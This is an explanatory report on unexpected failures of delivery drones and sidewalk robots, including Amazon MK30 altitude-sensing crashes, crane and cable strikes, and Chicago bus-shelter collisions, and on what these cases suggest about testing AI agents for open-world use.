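# Unexpected failures of early delivery drones and sidewalk robots, and what they show about preparing AI agents for the open world

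## How delivery drones and sidewalk robots work, and what counts as an unexpected failure

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a parcel of a few pounds from a shop or warehouse to a customer's home. A sidewalk robot is a wheeled, battery-powered box that makes the same kind of delivery along the pavement, at a walking or slow jogging pace. Both steer themselves for most or all of a trip. Companies began running them commercially in the 2010s, and during the 2020s the trials grew into daily services in suburbs, on university campuses and in city centres. The machines work in yards and streets that the companies do not control, among bystanders who have not chosen to use them.

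Some failures of early delivery drones and sidewalk robots appeared only in public use. This makes them a useful precedent for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools or equipment. A developer who releases an agent is in much the same position as a drone company that opens in a new city. Pre-deployment testing consists of the simulation, test-range work and supervised trials that come before a system or a new version serves the public. It covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, so the system first meets other situations in public use.

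### The operators and their scale

The main drone operators are Zipline, Wing and Amazon Prime Air. Zipline began by flying blood and vaccines in Rwanda and Ghana, and now makes about 70% of its flights in the United States. Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.5 million deliveries by July, a million of them in the previous year. Wing, a Google offshoot, had made "well over one million" by June, according to its own release in sUAS News, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). Both fly for Walmart, whose drone programme has passed 2 million deliveries and will add 300 Zipline sites, according to *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Wing's part of the network was open to more than 3 million customers by October, when *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) described plans for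 more than 270 stores. Amazon, which had only just passed 100 deliveries in 2023, now flies from 11 sites in seven states and says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages this year.

Starship has the largest fleet of sidewalk robots, with more than 3,000 in eight countries. By April they had made 10 million deliveries and travelled 22 million kilometres, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). The company had made 25,000 deliveries around 2019, when Scientific American's *Out of the Way, Human!* covered it. Serve Robotics (2026) has deployed more than 2,000 robots in American cities, and Coco Robotics (2026) has made more than 500,000 deliveries in the United States and Europe.

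These totals come from the companies, and they count different things. A failure rate needs a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours, deliveries or tasks, and a careless choice could make the rate several times too high or too low. Of Serve's 2,000 robots, 792 were at work on an average day in the second quarter, and that number includes indoor robots in hospitals. DroneXL (2026) reported that Amazon's hub in Richardson, Texas, has permission for up to 1,000 flights a day but was filling about 150 orders a day. Coco wrote in February of "millions of miles" of driving. A month later, in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, its head of safety spoke of "more than one million miles of deliveries". The larger figure may include driving without an order on board.

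### A drone delivery, step by step

In a draft environmental assessment, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how Amazon plans flights for its current drone, the MK30. The customer confirms a delivery point on the property when placing a first order. Amazon's planning software then assigns a drone and fixes the whole flight path before take-off, keeping it clear of other flights. Traffic is still light. DroneXL reported that the hub in Baton Rouge holds 20 drones and can fly 10 at once. Wing plans its routes in a similar way, using weather, known obstacles and airspace restrictions, and says that a drone stays put if its automated checks find a problem (Wing, 2021). Because these routes account only for known obstacles, the drone must detect any others with its own sensors.

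Six propellers lift the MK30 straight up. It then flies on its wings at up to 73 mph, as far as 7.5 miles from base, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. It flies out at 180 to 279 feet above the ground and returns at 279 to 377 feet, so outgoing and returning drones stay at different heights. Software searches the camera images for other aircraft and steers the drone around them.

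According to Chain Store Age, the drone descends vertically over the yard to about 13 feet, checks for people, pets and cars, drops the package and climbs away. Maps help least during the descent. Amazon says the drone has to detect obstacles that satellite images may have missed, such as trampolines and clotheslines. It relies on machine-learning software trained to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. How well such software handles a particular object depends a good deal on whether the training images included something similar.

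Wing and Zipline keep the aircraft farther from the ground. Wing's drone hovers at about 25 feet and lowers the package on a winch, according to the company's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Zipline's drone stays about 330 feet up and lowers a pod with its own small propellers, which finds its target using two infrared cameras for depth and a wide-angle colour camera. In Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards*, a Zipline engineer says the pod can tell flat concrete from a flat swimming pool, a distinction its designers had to anticipate. A tether keeps the aircraft's rotors out of the yard but introduces a different hazard, a line hanging in the air above it.

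Some delivery drones have fallbacks for when something goes wrong. A separate computer on Amazon's MK30 monitors the main flight controller. If it detects an anomaly, it can pass control to a backup and send the drone home. In bad weather, or after several systems fail, the MK30 can switch to vertical flight, scan for a clear spot and land, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". Wing's drones can also abort and return, or make a contingency landing. Zipline's drones carry two flight computers, and a recent mid-flight switch from one to the other saved a delivery, according to *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, an account by Zipline investor Sequoia Capital.

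Amazon designed the MK30 so that no single point of failure can cause a loss of control. Duplicate parts protect well against a fault in one of them, but much less against a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several safeguards together. For example, two identical altitude sensors in the same cloud of dust will probably both be wrong.

A remote operator is a person who watches a robot from a distance and can steer or stop it. For drones, the job is now closer to air traffic supervision than to piloting. Amazon had an operator in command of an earlier drone from a control room just behind the launch pad. Each Wing pilot oversees many flights across a whole service area, and an individual flight needs no human action. Zipline runs all its US flights from two centres. Nobody at Amazon watches a live feed from the cameras on its MK30 drone, so the onboard software has to handle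 anything odd in the yard without human help.

### A sidewalk delivery, step by step

A sidewalk robot also starts from a map. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that before Coco opens in a new city, its robots spend about a week driving around to record sidewalks, ramps, poles, construction zones and narrow paths. Coco also runs the driving software in a digital replica of the city, with simulated pedestrians and vehicles.

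Restaurant staff put the order in the robot's compartment and close the lid. The robot follows a route on the map, typically a mile or two long, at about 5 mph. Coco's newest model, Coco 2, can also drive on roads and in bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 mph. The customer unlocks the lid with a phone at the door, and the robot then drives back or goes to its next pickup.

Sidewalk robots and drones use the same few kinds of sensor, in combinations that vary by maker. Makers combine sensors because each kind has different weaknesses. Cameras give detailed images but need light, and snow or dirt on the lens ruins the images. Lidar measures distance precisely by timing laser pulses, but the pulses can pass through clean glass, and rain or dust can scatter them. Ultrasound times echoes of sound and can detect glass, but it works only over a few metres. Satellite positioning places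 the robot on its map to within a few metres, but it is less accurate between tall buildings, where signals bounce off the walls.

Remote operators played a larger role with sidewalk robots than with drones, but that role has shrunk. Around 2019, Starship's robots mostly drove themselves in mapped areas while people monitored them and stepped in when necessary. Starship now claims more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". Coco's earlier robots relied on remote drivers, and the company built Coco 2 to operate without them. When a Coco robot needs help, connecting it to an operator takes under 300 milliseconds, according to Sacra's investment research piece *Ground robots win on reliability*. The operator then needs more time to understand the scene.

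A sidewalk robot in trouble can also just stop, which a drone in the air cannot do. Stopping is usually safe, but less so in the middle of a crossing or on a narrow pavement when a wheelchair user is coming the other way.

### Terms for an open world

A machine's *operational design domain* is the range of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For the MK30 drone, it includes light rain. For sidewalk robots, it depends partly on the law. Kovacic, Marvin and While (2024) found in *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* that Californian cities were experimenting with prohibitive, permissive and collaborative rules, so a robot's domain may end at a city limit.

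To see how the other terms differ, suppose a company builds a robot to carry library books across a campus on paved paths, in daylight, with no snow on the ground. The company gathers its data and runs its trials in summer.

In September the students return, and the paths hold ten times as many people. The robot is still inside its domain and encounters the same kinds of things, but in different proportions. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which engineers built and tested a system and those in which it operates.

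One afternoon, a dog on a long lead wanders to the opposite side of the path from its owner. The company's simulator includes dogs and owners but not leads, so the software treats the gap between them as free space. This is an *edge case*, a rare situation that developers and simulators have not modelled or have modelled badly.

Then some art students hang a sheet of mirror film across the path. The camera images show clear pavement running on ahead. Nothing of the sort featured in the design assumptions, the training data or the tests, and that absence is what defines *novelty*, which can be an event, a behaviour or a combination as well as an object. (If a librarian sends the robot out after a snowfall, on the other hand, it has simply left its operational design domain, and most of the blame for what follows belongs to the librarian.)

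*Open-world robustness* is how well a system keeps working safely when it encounters things its designers did not list. The robot is robust in this sense if it picks up an ultrasound echo from the mirror film, stops and calls an operator, even though its software has no category for mirror film. Good summer results would not make it robust if it drove straight through the film.

A single event can belong to two of these categories. What counts as novel also depends on the system. Dust is common in Arizona, but Prime Air discovered only after it had begun flying there that dust was interfering with its drones' altitude sensors, FLYING reported.

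### Three meanings of "unexpected"

People call failures unexpected for different reasons. Sometimes nobody had listed the hazard. Dust in Arizona may be an example, but confirming that would require Amazon's internal hazard lists.

In other cases the engineers had listed the hazard and thought they had it under control. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing out of a yard in Waco, Texas. Amazon knew about thin lines in back yards, since its own description of the drone mentions clotheslines. Mischief is a similar case for sidewalk robots. Around 2019 Scientific American described pranksters, nosy dogs, passers-by who kicked the robots and children who covered their sensors with snow. A company that loses a robot to vandals in 2026 may have misjudged how often that happens or how well its defences work, but it can hardly say the hazard was unknown.

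A failure can also be unexpected when each condition was familiar but the combination was not. Wet pavement, low sun and a glass wall could each appear in a test plan without anyone having tried all three together. A list of 30 conditions yields 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a team that has tested each condition only on its own has covered none of them.

These meanings are worth keeping apart because their remedies differ. If a hazard was never listed, engineers need to search more widely before release. If a control failed, they need to test that control harder, and adding items to the list will not help. If a combination caused the failure, they need to pick out the few combinations that matter from thousands that do not.

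Public statements seldom make clear which meaning of "unexpected" applies. After a Coco robot broke a glass bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, the company called it the first time one of its robots had "collided with a structure like this". The statement covers how often such collisions had happened, but not whether Coco's engineers had glass shelters on their list of possible hazards.

### What each kind of evidence picks up

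Accident investigators examine a few cases in depth. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, can obtain flight data and often establish a cause, but it only investigates events that meet a threshold. It classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and declined to investigate, although the FAA opened an inquiry. Most near misses that cause no damage fall below any such threshold.

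Press and company reports also cover less serious incidents, but unevenly, because what becomes public depends on who was filming, who had to report and whose version a newspaper obtained. In Chicago, a security camera and a video on Reddit documented one of two broken bus shelters. City records listed other incidents, including a Coco robot "recovered" from a canal and three Serve robots "flipped". According to an account in Government Technology, a man who tripped over a Serve robot needed stitches and a tetanus shot, while a Serve representative said that the person "simply walked away".

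The meaning of "incident" also varies. In July 2026 Zipline claimed 135 million miles "without a safety incident". By November, in the Walmart announcement that Ohlemeier published, the claim was 150 million miles without a "major" one. Sequoia Capital cites "zero incidents" alongside the story of the flight that the second computer saved, so a successful fallback evidently does not count as an incident.

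Field researchers watch robots from the pavement, or fly a drone near animals, and record what happens. They notice people helping robots, detours and startled birds, which no company would log as failures. Their samples are small and their visits short, so they rarely see events that occur once in a hundred thousand trips.

Test rules list the hazards that a regulator and a manufacturer anticipated, and how much proof the regulator wanted for each. They don't include actual failures, but because companies seldom publish their own hazard lists, these rules are often the best public record of what anyone expected.

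## Accident investigations of delivery drones

Between December 2024 and November 2026, Amazon's MK30 drones twice cut their own power in mid-air, twice hit a crane, twice hit overhead cables and once hit an apartment building. The power cuts happened on Amazon's test range, and the collisions happened where people live and work.

The NTSB has named a probable cause for the power cuts. It has published a timeline of the crane strikes, accurate to the second, but has not named a cause. The cable strikes and the building crash have no official explanation yet.

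### Motors that stopped in the air

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 am, an MK30 delivery drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet, over a taxiway. These details come from *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

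An MK30 can weigh up to 82 pounds, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later crash at the same range, in which a drone hit a cart during an obstacle test. A fall from 217 feet lasts about four seconds, so a remote operator has no time to respond usefully.

Both drones had misread their height. The MK30 uses lidar to measure its distance from the ground, and it stops its propellers once it has landed. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register a landing and carry out its normal shutdown while the drones were still about 200 feet up. The shutdown rule was reasonable, but it depended on the lidar readings being correct. Amazon designed the MK30 to have no single point of failure, and its six propellers protect it against the loss of one motor. But the altitude estimate seems to have been a single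 point of failure, because one software decision based on it stopped all six propellers.

The NTSB listed the probable cause for one of the drones as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the agency's data entry reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

The sources conflict on whether rain played a part. Bloomberg reports light rain that morning and, citing the NTSB, says the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the update did this by making the sensors more sensitive, but it also quotes an NTSB statement to the New York Post that attributes the crashes to the new software and does not mention rain. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

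Both accounts could be right. For its report on the later Pendleton crash, the NTSB used a weather observation made 20 minutes after the event at the airport's station, about a mile from the site. If the December report relied on a similar observation, it could easily have missed a light shower. The data entry for December lists "visual" weather conditions, but that category depends on visibility and cloud, which often remain good enough in light rain. Bloomberg's account is the more specific of the two, and I consider rain a likely trigger, though the public evidence does not confirm it.

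If the fault appeared only in rain, the update would have looked harmless in any number of dry test flights. Otherwise, a few ordinary flights should have exposed the fault.

Bloomberg's sources also pointed to Amazon's removal of the squat switches from the MK30. On the company's previous delivery drone, the MK27, these were two metal prongs under the body that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. A lidar that mistook rain for the ground at 217 feet could therefore not have confirmed a landing by itself. Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon removed the switches, but one source suggested a link to how the drones deliver. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in a customer's yard, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from the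 air and lands only at its base.

Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading. Company spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was "irresponsible" to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her objection is reasonable, since nobody can rerun the flights and mechanical switches can jam. Still, Amazon's remedy was to combine several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The MK27's two-out-of-three rule had provided roughly the same protection.

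A crash in England involved a similar command. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported that another operator's drone lost power while approaching a landing site next to Coventry Hospital and came down in a wooded area. A remote pilot and a safety remote pilot shared control of the drone. Because of a software bug and a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots, it took off while the safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm". That setting had no effect until the drone came within range of the controller, which then cut power to the motors. The flight was the sixth in a row, and the team was preparing to demonstrate flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.

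In Coventry, safety equipment brought the drone down. Engineers could program a drone to ignore a disarm command in flight, but then a safety pilot could not use the command to bring down an out-of-control drone.

### Dust in Arizona

Dust, like rain, can get between a lidar and the ground. Amazon suspended its commercial service in January 2025 over concerns about dust, and said that the Pendleton crashes were not the "primary reason". In a blog post described by Claims Journal, Amazon said that dust at its Phoenix-area operation could interfere with sensor readings and, in "extremely rare cases", lead to inaccurate altitude data. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March. Test flights resumed that month and commercial deliveries in April.

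None of these reports links a crash to dust, so Amazon may have caught the problem before it brought down a drone.

Rain and dust affect a lidar in much the same way, since both scatter its pulses, but an engineer working through a list of weather conditions would probably test them separately. A filter designed for raindrops might still let dust through. Requiring other sensors to confirm what the lidar detects protects against both, and perhaps against smoke or blowing snow, so it prepares a drone for the open world better than a longer list of weather conditions would. It works only if the other sensors do not fail in the same conditions, and a camera looking down through a dust cloud may do no better than the lidar. Kudrna declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders cannot judge how independent its inputs are.

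### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s from Amazon's hub in Tolleson, near Phoenix, flew into the same crane nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual narratives draw on flight data and on accounts from Amazon, first responders and the crane operator. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces both, and they give this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
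|---|---|
| 05:30 | A truck-mounted crane arrives at a job site about 1.25 miles north-east of the hub. |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the surrounding rooftops and find no obstructions. |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane. |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the hub. |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop at about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane. The crane operator feels an impact and stops work. |
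| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the hub. |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 feet. |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane. |

Amazon expected obstacles to appear near its routes, so it sent crews to look for them twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane was already on the site during the morning scan, but workers did not begin to erect it until half an hour later. The first drone hit it about two hours before the next scan was due.

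The scans relied on a skyline that was clear at seven staying clear until noon. That is a fair assumption for buildings and radio masts, which take days or weeks to go up, but the Tolleson crane went up in half an hour at most. It then stood for almost two hours before the first drone hit it, so hourly scans would probably have caught it, although they could still miss a crane that went up just before a flight. The crane was also tall enough to obstruct the drones at any height they were likely to use on the way out. Amazon plans outgoing flights at 180 to 279 feet, and this model of crane can reach about 300 feet with the extension fitted that day.

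The drones' own sensors should have been a second safeguard. Amazon designed the MK30 to detect and avoid obstacles in flight, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix*. NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the agency's records, lists daylight, calm wind and ten miles of visibility at the time of the first strike, so bad weather does not explain the failure. The first drone held its easterly heading until its data stopped. At the MK30's top speed of 73 mph, it would have covered the last 150 feet in about a second and a half. The NTSB's narratives do not explain why the sensors failed to prevent either collision.

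They also leave the height of the impacts unresolved. The flight data put both drones at about 200 feet, while the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The operator may have misjudged the height of the impacts. But if the drones were 35 to 50 feet lower than their data indicated, their altitude sensing was at fault again.

The second drone repeated the first one's flight almost exactly. The first drone's data stopped 99 seconds after it left the hub, and the second began its final descent 99 seconds after it left, according to its track data in NTSB Reports. The two drones were the same model, flew at the same height and depended on the same morning scan. Whatever prevented the first from avoiding the crane was likely to affect the second too, which makes this a common-cause failure.

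The first collision was the only new information that morning, and the second flight went ahead anyway. The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, which was enough time to apply a simple rule, such as holding all departures when a drone disappears. The narratives do not record when Amazon's staff noticed the loss or whether they had such a rule. The crane operator knew about the collision immediately and was still assessing it when the second drone hit.

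The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes suggested "a systemic problem", FLYING reported. The timeline supports that view. Better obstacle detection would have helped both drones, but a warning about the first collision could have saved the second drone even without better sensors.

Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB reported a battery fire and substantial damage to both drones. Amazon resumed flights in Arizona after 48 hours, according to DroneXL (2025), and days later another MK30 made an unplanned landing in nearby Goodyear.

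### Cables and a building

An Amazon drone struck an internet cable in Waco on 18 November 2025, seven weeks after the Tolleson accident and in the same month that Amazon opened its Waco service. The drone had delivered its package and was climbing away when it "clipped a thin, overhead internet cable", according to Amazon in Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The strike damaged the drone's propellers, but it made a safe contingent landing. Amazon itself reported the strike and paid for the repair. The FAA had certified that drone in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*.

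On 20 November 2026, another MK30 delivered shampoo to a home in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage or shed, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The drone also became tangled in power lines, and the utility had to cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Amazon reported no injuries.

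Early reports differ on some details. Betz's summary in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (2026) mentions power lines and the garage, while the FAA's preliminary notice lists the fibre cable first, then the garage and the power lines. Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), which quotes that notice, reported that the NTSB was gathering information but had not decided whether to investigate. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) describes both the FAA and the NTSB as investigating.

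Thin cables are hard for cameras to detect. A cable one centimetre thick and ten metres away appears little more than one pixel thick in a 2,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view. It may not stand out at all against leaves or a bright sky.

That does not explain why both drones hit a cable on the way up. Each had presumably passed the cable's height safely while descending into the yard. Wind may have pushed the drones sideways, or they may have started moving forward too early in the climb. Their sensors may also cover the ground below better than the air above. The FAA has not published a finding on either strike.

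The hazard in Huntington Woods was familiar to Amazon, which knew about cables even before its drone hit one in Waco. Either Amazon's defences did not improve enough in the year between the two strikes, or they improved but the number of flights grew. Even a small risk per flight will eventually produce another strike if a company makes thousands of flights a day.

The contingent landing worked after the strike in Waco, and the damage was limited to a broken cable and some propellers. After the strike in Huntington Woods, the drone ended up on a roof among power lines. To make a contingent landing, a drone must still be able to hover and steer towards a clear spot, and a collision can take away that ability.

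Investigators have not established why an MK30 flew into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. Daleo reported in FLYING that a resident, Cessy Johnson, had begun filming the drone because she had never seen one in action, and her video shows the crash.

### Deliveries as a measure of exposure

Amazon said in November 2026 that its drones were making nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Slashdot. That rate equals about 2.2 million flights a year, far more than the "hundreds of thousands" of packages Amazon reported delivering in 2026. The gap is probably due to recent growth, though the daily figure may also include flights without a customer's package.

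Two of the crashes described here happened in 2026, in Richardson and Huntington Woods. If "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to 900,000 deliveries, the rate is one known crash per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries. The true rate could be higher, because some crashes may not be public. Two crashes are also too few to show a trend.

FLYING reported in November 2025 that Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 in 2023. Without a current count, nobody outside the company can estimate even a rough incident rate for 2025 from the two crane strikes, the Waco cable strike and the Goodyear landing, or work out whether the MK30 became safer between 2025 and 2026.

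Amazon appears in more drone crash headlines than Wing or Zipline, which had together made more than 2 million deliveries by November 2025. Amazon's drones may well crash more often per delivery, but to establish that, an analyst would need crash counts from all three companies that use the same definition of a crash, along with delivery totals for the same period.

The best measure of exposure depends on the hazard. Deliveries suit cable strikes, since an MK30 normally climbs out of a yard once per delivery. The risk of hitting a crane depends more on the miles flown at crane height near building sites. For the Pendleton fault, the relevant number is landings with the updated software, and perhaps only landings in rain. A company could make 100,000 deliveries in dry weather and learn almost nothing about the risk from that fault.

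### Which events investigators take up

The NTSB seems to choose which cases to investigate largely by damage. It investigated at Pendleton and Tolleson, where it classed the damage as substantial, and declined to investigate in Waco, where the drone landed under control. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but damage is a poor guide to how much investigators can learn from an event. The Waco and Huntington Woods strikes began in the same way. Investigators could have examined why the drone in Waco did not avoid the cable, and the NTSB could have issued a safety recommendation well before the Huntington Woods strike, though Amazon might not have found a fix in time.

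Some investigations are also fairly limited. The NTSB did not travel to the scene of the February 2025 crash at Pendleton, and it relied on Amazon's statement that the drone had no mechanical fault. The report's format suits aircraft with people on board. It gives the remote pilot's age, flying hours and medical certificate, but not the drone's software version. Its findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the drone was responding to obstacles by itself.

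The probable cause statement for the December 2024 crashes is similarly brief. It cites the software update without explaining what the update changed or why no other sensor overrode the lidar. The public knows about the missing switches and the two-out-of-three rule because people familiar with the drone talked to Bloomberg.

Even so, investigators can obtain evidence that reporters and researchers seldom get. Without the flight data from Tolleson, nobody outside Amazon would know that the second drone was still at the hub seven minutes after the first collision. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. The process can be slow, however. The NTSB published its report on the February 2025 crash after 11 weeks, but federal inquiries into the Tolleson strikes were still open almost 14 months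 afterward.

Amazon disclosed the dust problem in its own blog post, without any investigation. Near misses usually leave no public record, although the sensor data from a drone that passed within a foot of a cable could help engineers prevent future strikes.

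## Incident reports on sidewalk robots

The NTSB obtained flight data after two drones hit a crane in Tolleson, but no national body obtains a sidewalk robot's data when it hits a bus shelter or a person. The public record of sidewalk robot incidents consists of news reports, bystanders' videos, complaints to city hotlines, a few police files and lawsuits, and company statements.

### How incidents become public

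Sidewalk robot incidents usually make the news because someone filmed them. In September 2025, a man on a mobility scooter recorded his collision with a Serve robot in West Hollywood. The video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Two years earlier, a Starship robot knocked down and injured a university employee in Arizona. That collision got little attention until reporters obtained the police report for 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024).

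Policy Options reported that researchers logged 40 dangerous near misses between robots and pedestrians in five days on one Arizona campus in 2021. Coco and Serve told Chicago of only a handful of safety incidents in all of 2025. The two counts are not directly comparable because the robots, places and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most awkward encounters are never officially recorded.

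Complaint lines, by contrast, overstate the danger, because they collect annoyances as well as hazards and people complain more after a crash has been in the news. Chicago added a category for delivery robots to its 311 line in December 2025, a year after Coco's robots arrived. Josh Robertson, who started a petition to pause the city's robot programme, spoke of "hundreds of incidents" submitted through the petition in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. Most of the people who sent those reports opposed the robots.

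The companies that operate the robots hold the best evidence about incidents. According to the Chicago Sun-Times (2026), two city departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, and Robertson wants the city to release its safety data. 404 Media reported that police on some campuses had instructions to contact Starship first after an incident so that the company could "lead" the investigation.

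The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, relies largely on press coverage for its robot incidents, so counting them does not give a measure independent of the press. For example, its entries on two crashes in Chicago, *Incident 1567* (2026) and *Incident 1568* (2026), each cite a single article from the local news site Block Club Chicago.

### Two Chicago bus shelters

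Accounts disagree about the dates of both crashes, which happened in the same week of March 2026. A Serve robot broke the first shelter, in West Town. Popular Science dated that crash to Monday 23 March, but Bayard Elfvin, whose company's security camera filmed it, told reporters it happened on Sunday morning. Several other outlets also give Sunday, so 22 March is almost certainly right. A Coco robot broke the second shelter, in Old Town. Coco confirmed that this happened on Tuesday 24 March, although *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (Jordan, 2026) put it on Monday.

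*Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, gives the fullest account of the causes. It places the Serve crash at about 4 pm and the Coco crash at about 8:30 am. Those times look swapped, since Elfvin remembered a morning crash and Block Club reported the Coco crash at about 4 pm. The hour matters because both companies blamed poor visibility. In late March, 4 pm in Chicago is about three hours before sunset, so the "muted lighting" that Coco described came from cloud, not dusk.

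Serve's robot, named Nasir, had driven almost halfway past the shelter when it veered into the glass and smashed through it, according to Popular Science's description of the video. It stood still briefly among the fragments, then backed up several feet. Another video shows it driving away and shedding glass onto the pavement. Serve said nobody reported an injury.

In the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026), Serve said that all three of the robot's sensor systems missed the glass at the same time. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, compared the design to Swiss cheese. Each layer of protection has holes that the other layers normally cover, but every sensor that depends on light can miss clean glass. Missing the glass was therefore a common-cause failure, even if each sensor was working as its maker intended.

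Serve says the robot did not detect the glass. That explains why it did not stop, but not why it turned towards the shelter. Perhaps the software mistook the inside of the shelter for open pavement and planned a path through it.

### Why clean glass is hard to detect

A clean glass pane reflects only about 8% of the light that strikes it head-on and lets most of the rest through. A lidar pulse therefore tends to pass through the pane, and the lidar measures the distance to whatever is behind it, such as a wall or a parked car. The small part of the pulse that the pane reflects bounces off as from a mirror, so it misses the sensor unless the pulse hit the pane almost squarely.

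Cameras fail for a related reason. Software estimates distance from visible detail, such as edges and textures, and a clean pane has very little. A pair of cameras can correctly measure the distance to the bench behind the glass by comparing two views of it, without detecting the glass.

Dirt makes the glass easier to detect because the particles scatter light in every direction, so some of the lidar pulse returns from any angle. It also gives the cameras a surface to focus on. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, told reporters that shelters gather dirt and snow in winter, which helps robots avoid them, but that a rainstorm can make the glass transparent again.

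Serve had launched in Chicago in September 2025, so its first spring there began in March. Its robots could have passed dirty shelters all winter without trouble, and Serve would have learned little from that about how they handled clean ones. This would be an ordinary, seasonal distribution shift. But nobody has published the condition of the West Town glass that morning, and Kumar presented his own explanation, a change in light and reflections, as a bet.

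Ultrasound avoids the problem because glass reflects nearly all airborne sound. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor for robots. It produces only a coarse picture but can detect that something is in the way. However, a smooth pane reflects sound as a mirror reflects light, so a robot that approaches at a shallow angle may receive a weak echo or none. Cost should not be a great obstacle. The Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia carry ultrasonic sensors alongside cameras and lidar and cost about $10,000 each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

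### The operator who steered through the shelter

A person made the final decision in the Coco crash. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had then chosen to get around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

People monitor Coco's robots at all times, while Serve's mostly drive themselves, according to the Chicago Sun-Times. A remote operator knows that bus shelters have walls even when the glass is invisible, but sees the street through the robot's own cameras. This makes the operator a less independent safeguard than it might appear, because the poor image that caused the software to fail probably misled the operator too.

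Some social media users suspected that the crash was caused by Coco's new positioning system, which Niantic Spatial had trained partly on images from *Pokémon Go* players. Coco had announced the system less than two weeks before the crash. A spokesperson told Popular Science that the company was still integrating it and that the crash had nothing to do with positioning, but no outside investigator has checked that.

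Serve changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters. This helps even if they fail to detect the glass, because halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. Serve also said it had improved how its software interprets glass and was updating its next generation of hardware. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. Under this rule, operators no longer have to judge from video whether the way is clear, which they cannot do reliably.

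Both quick fixes, a shelter rule and a slow zone around shelters, apply only to bus shelters. They would not help with a glass screen around a café terrace, which could defeat the same sensors. Serve's hardware changes might help, but the company has not explained what they are. Coco will have to put the shelter rule into its software as well, because it designed its newest robot to work without remote drivers.

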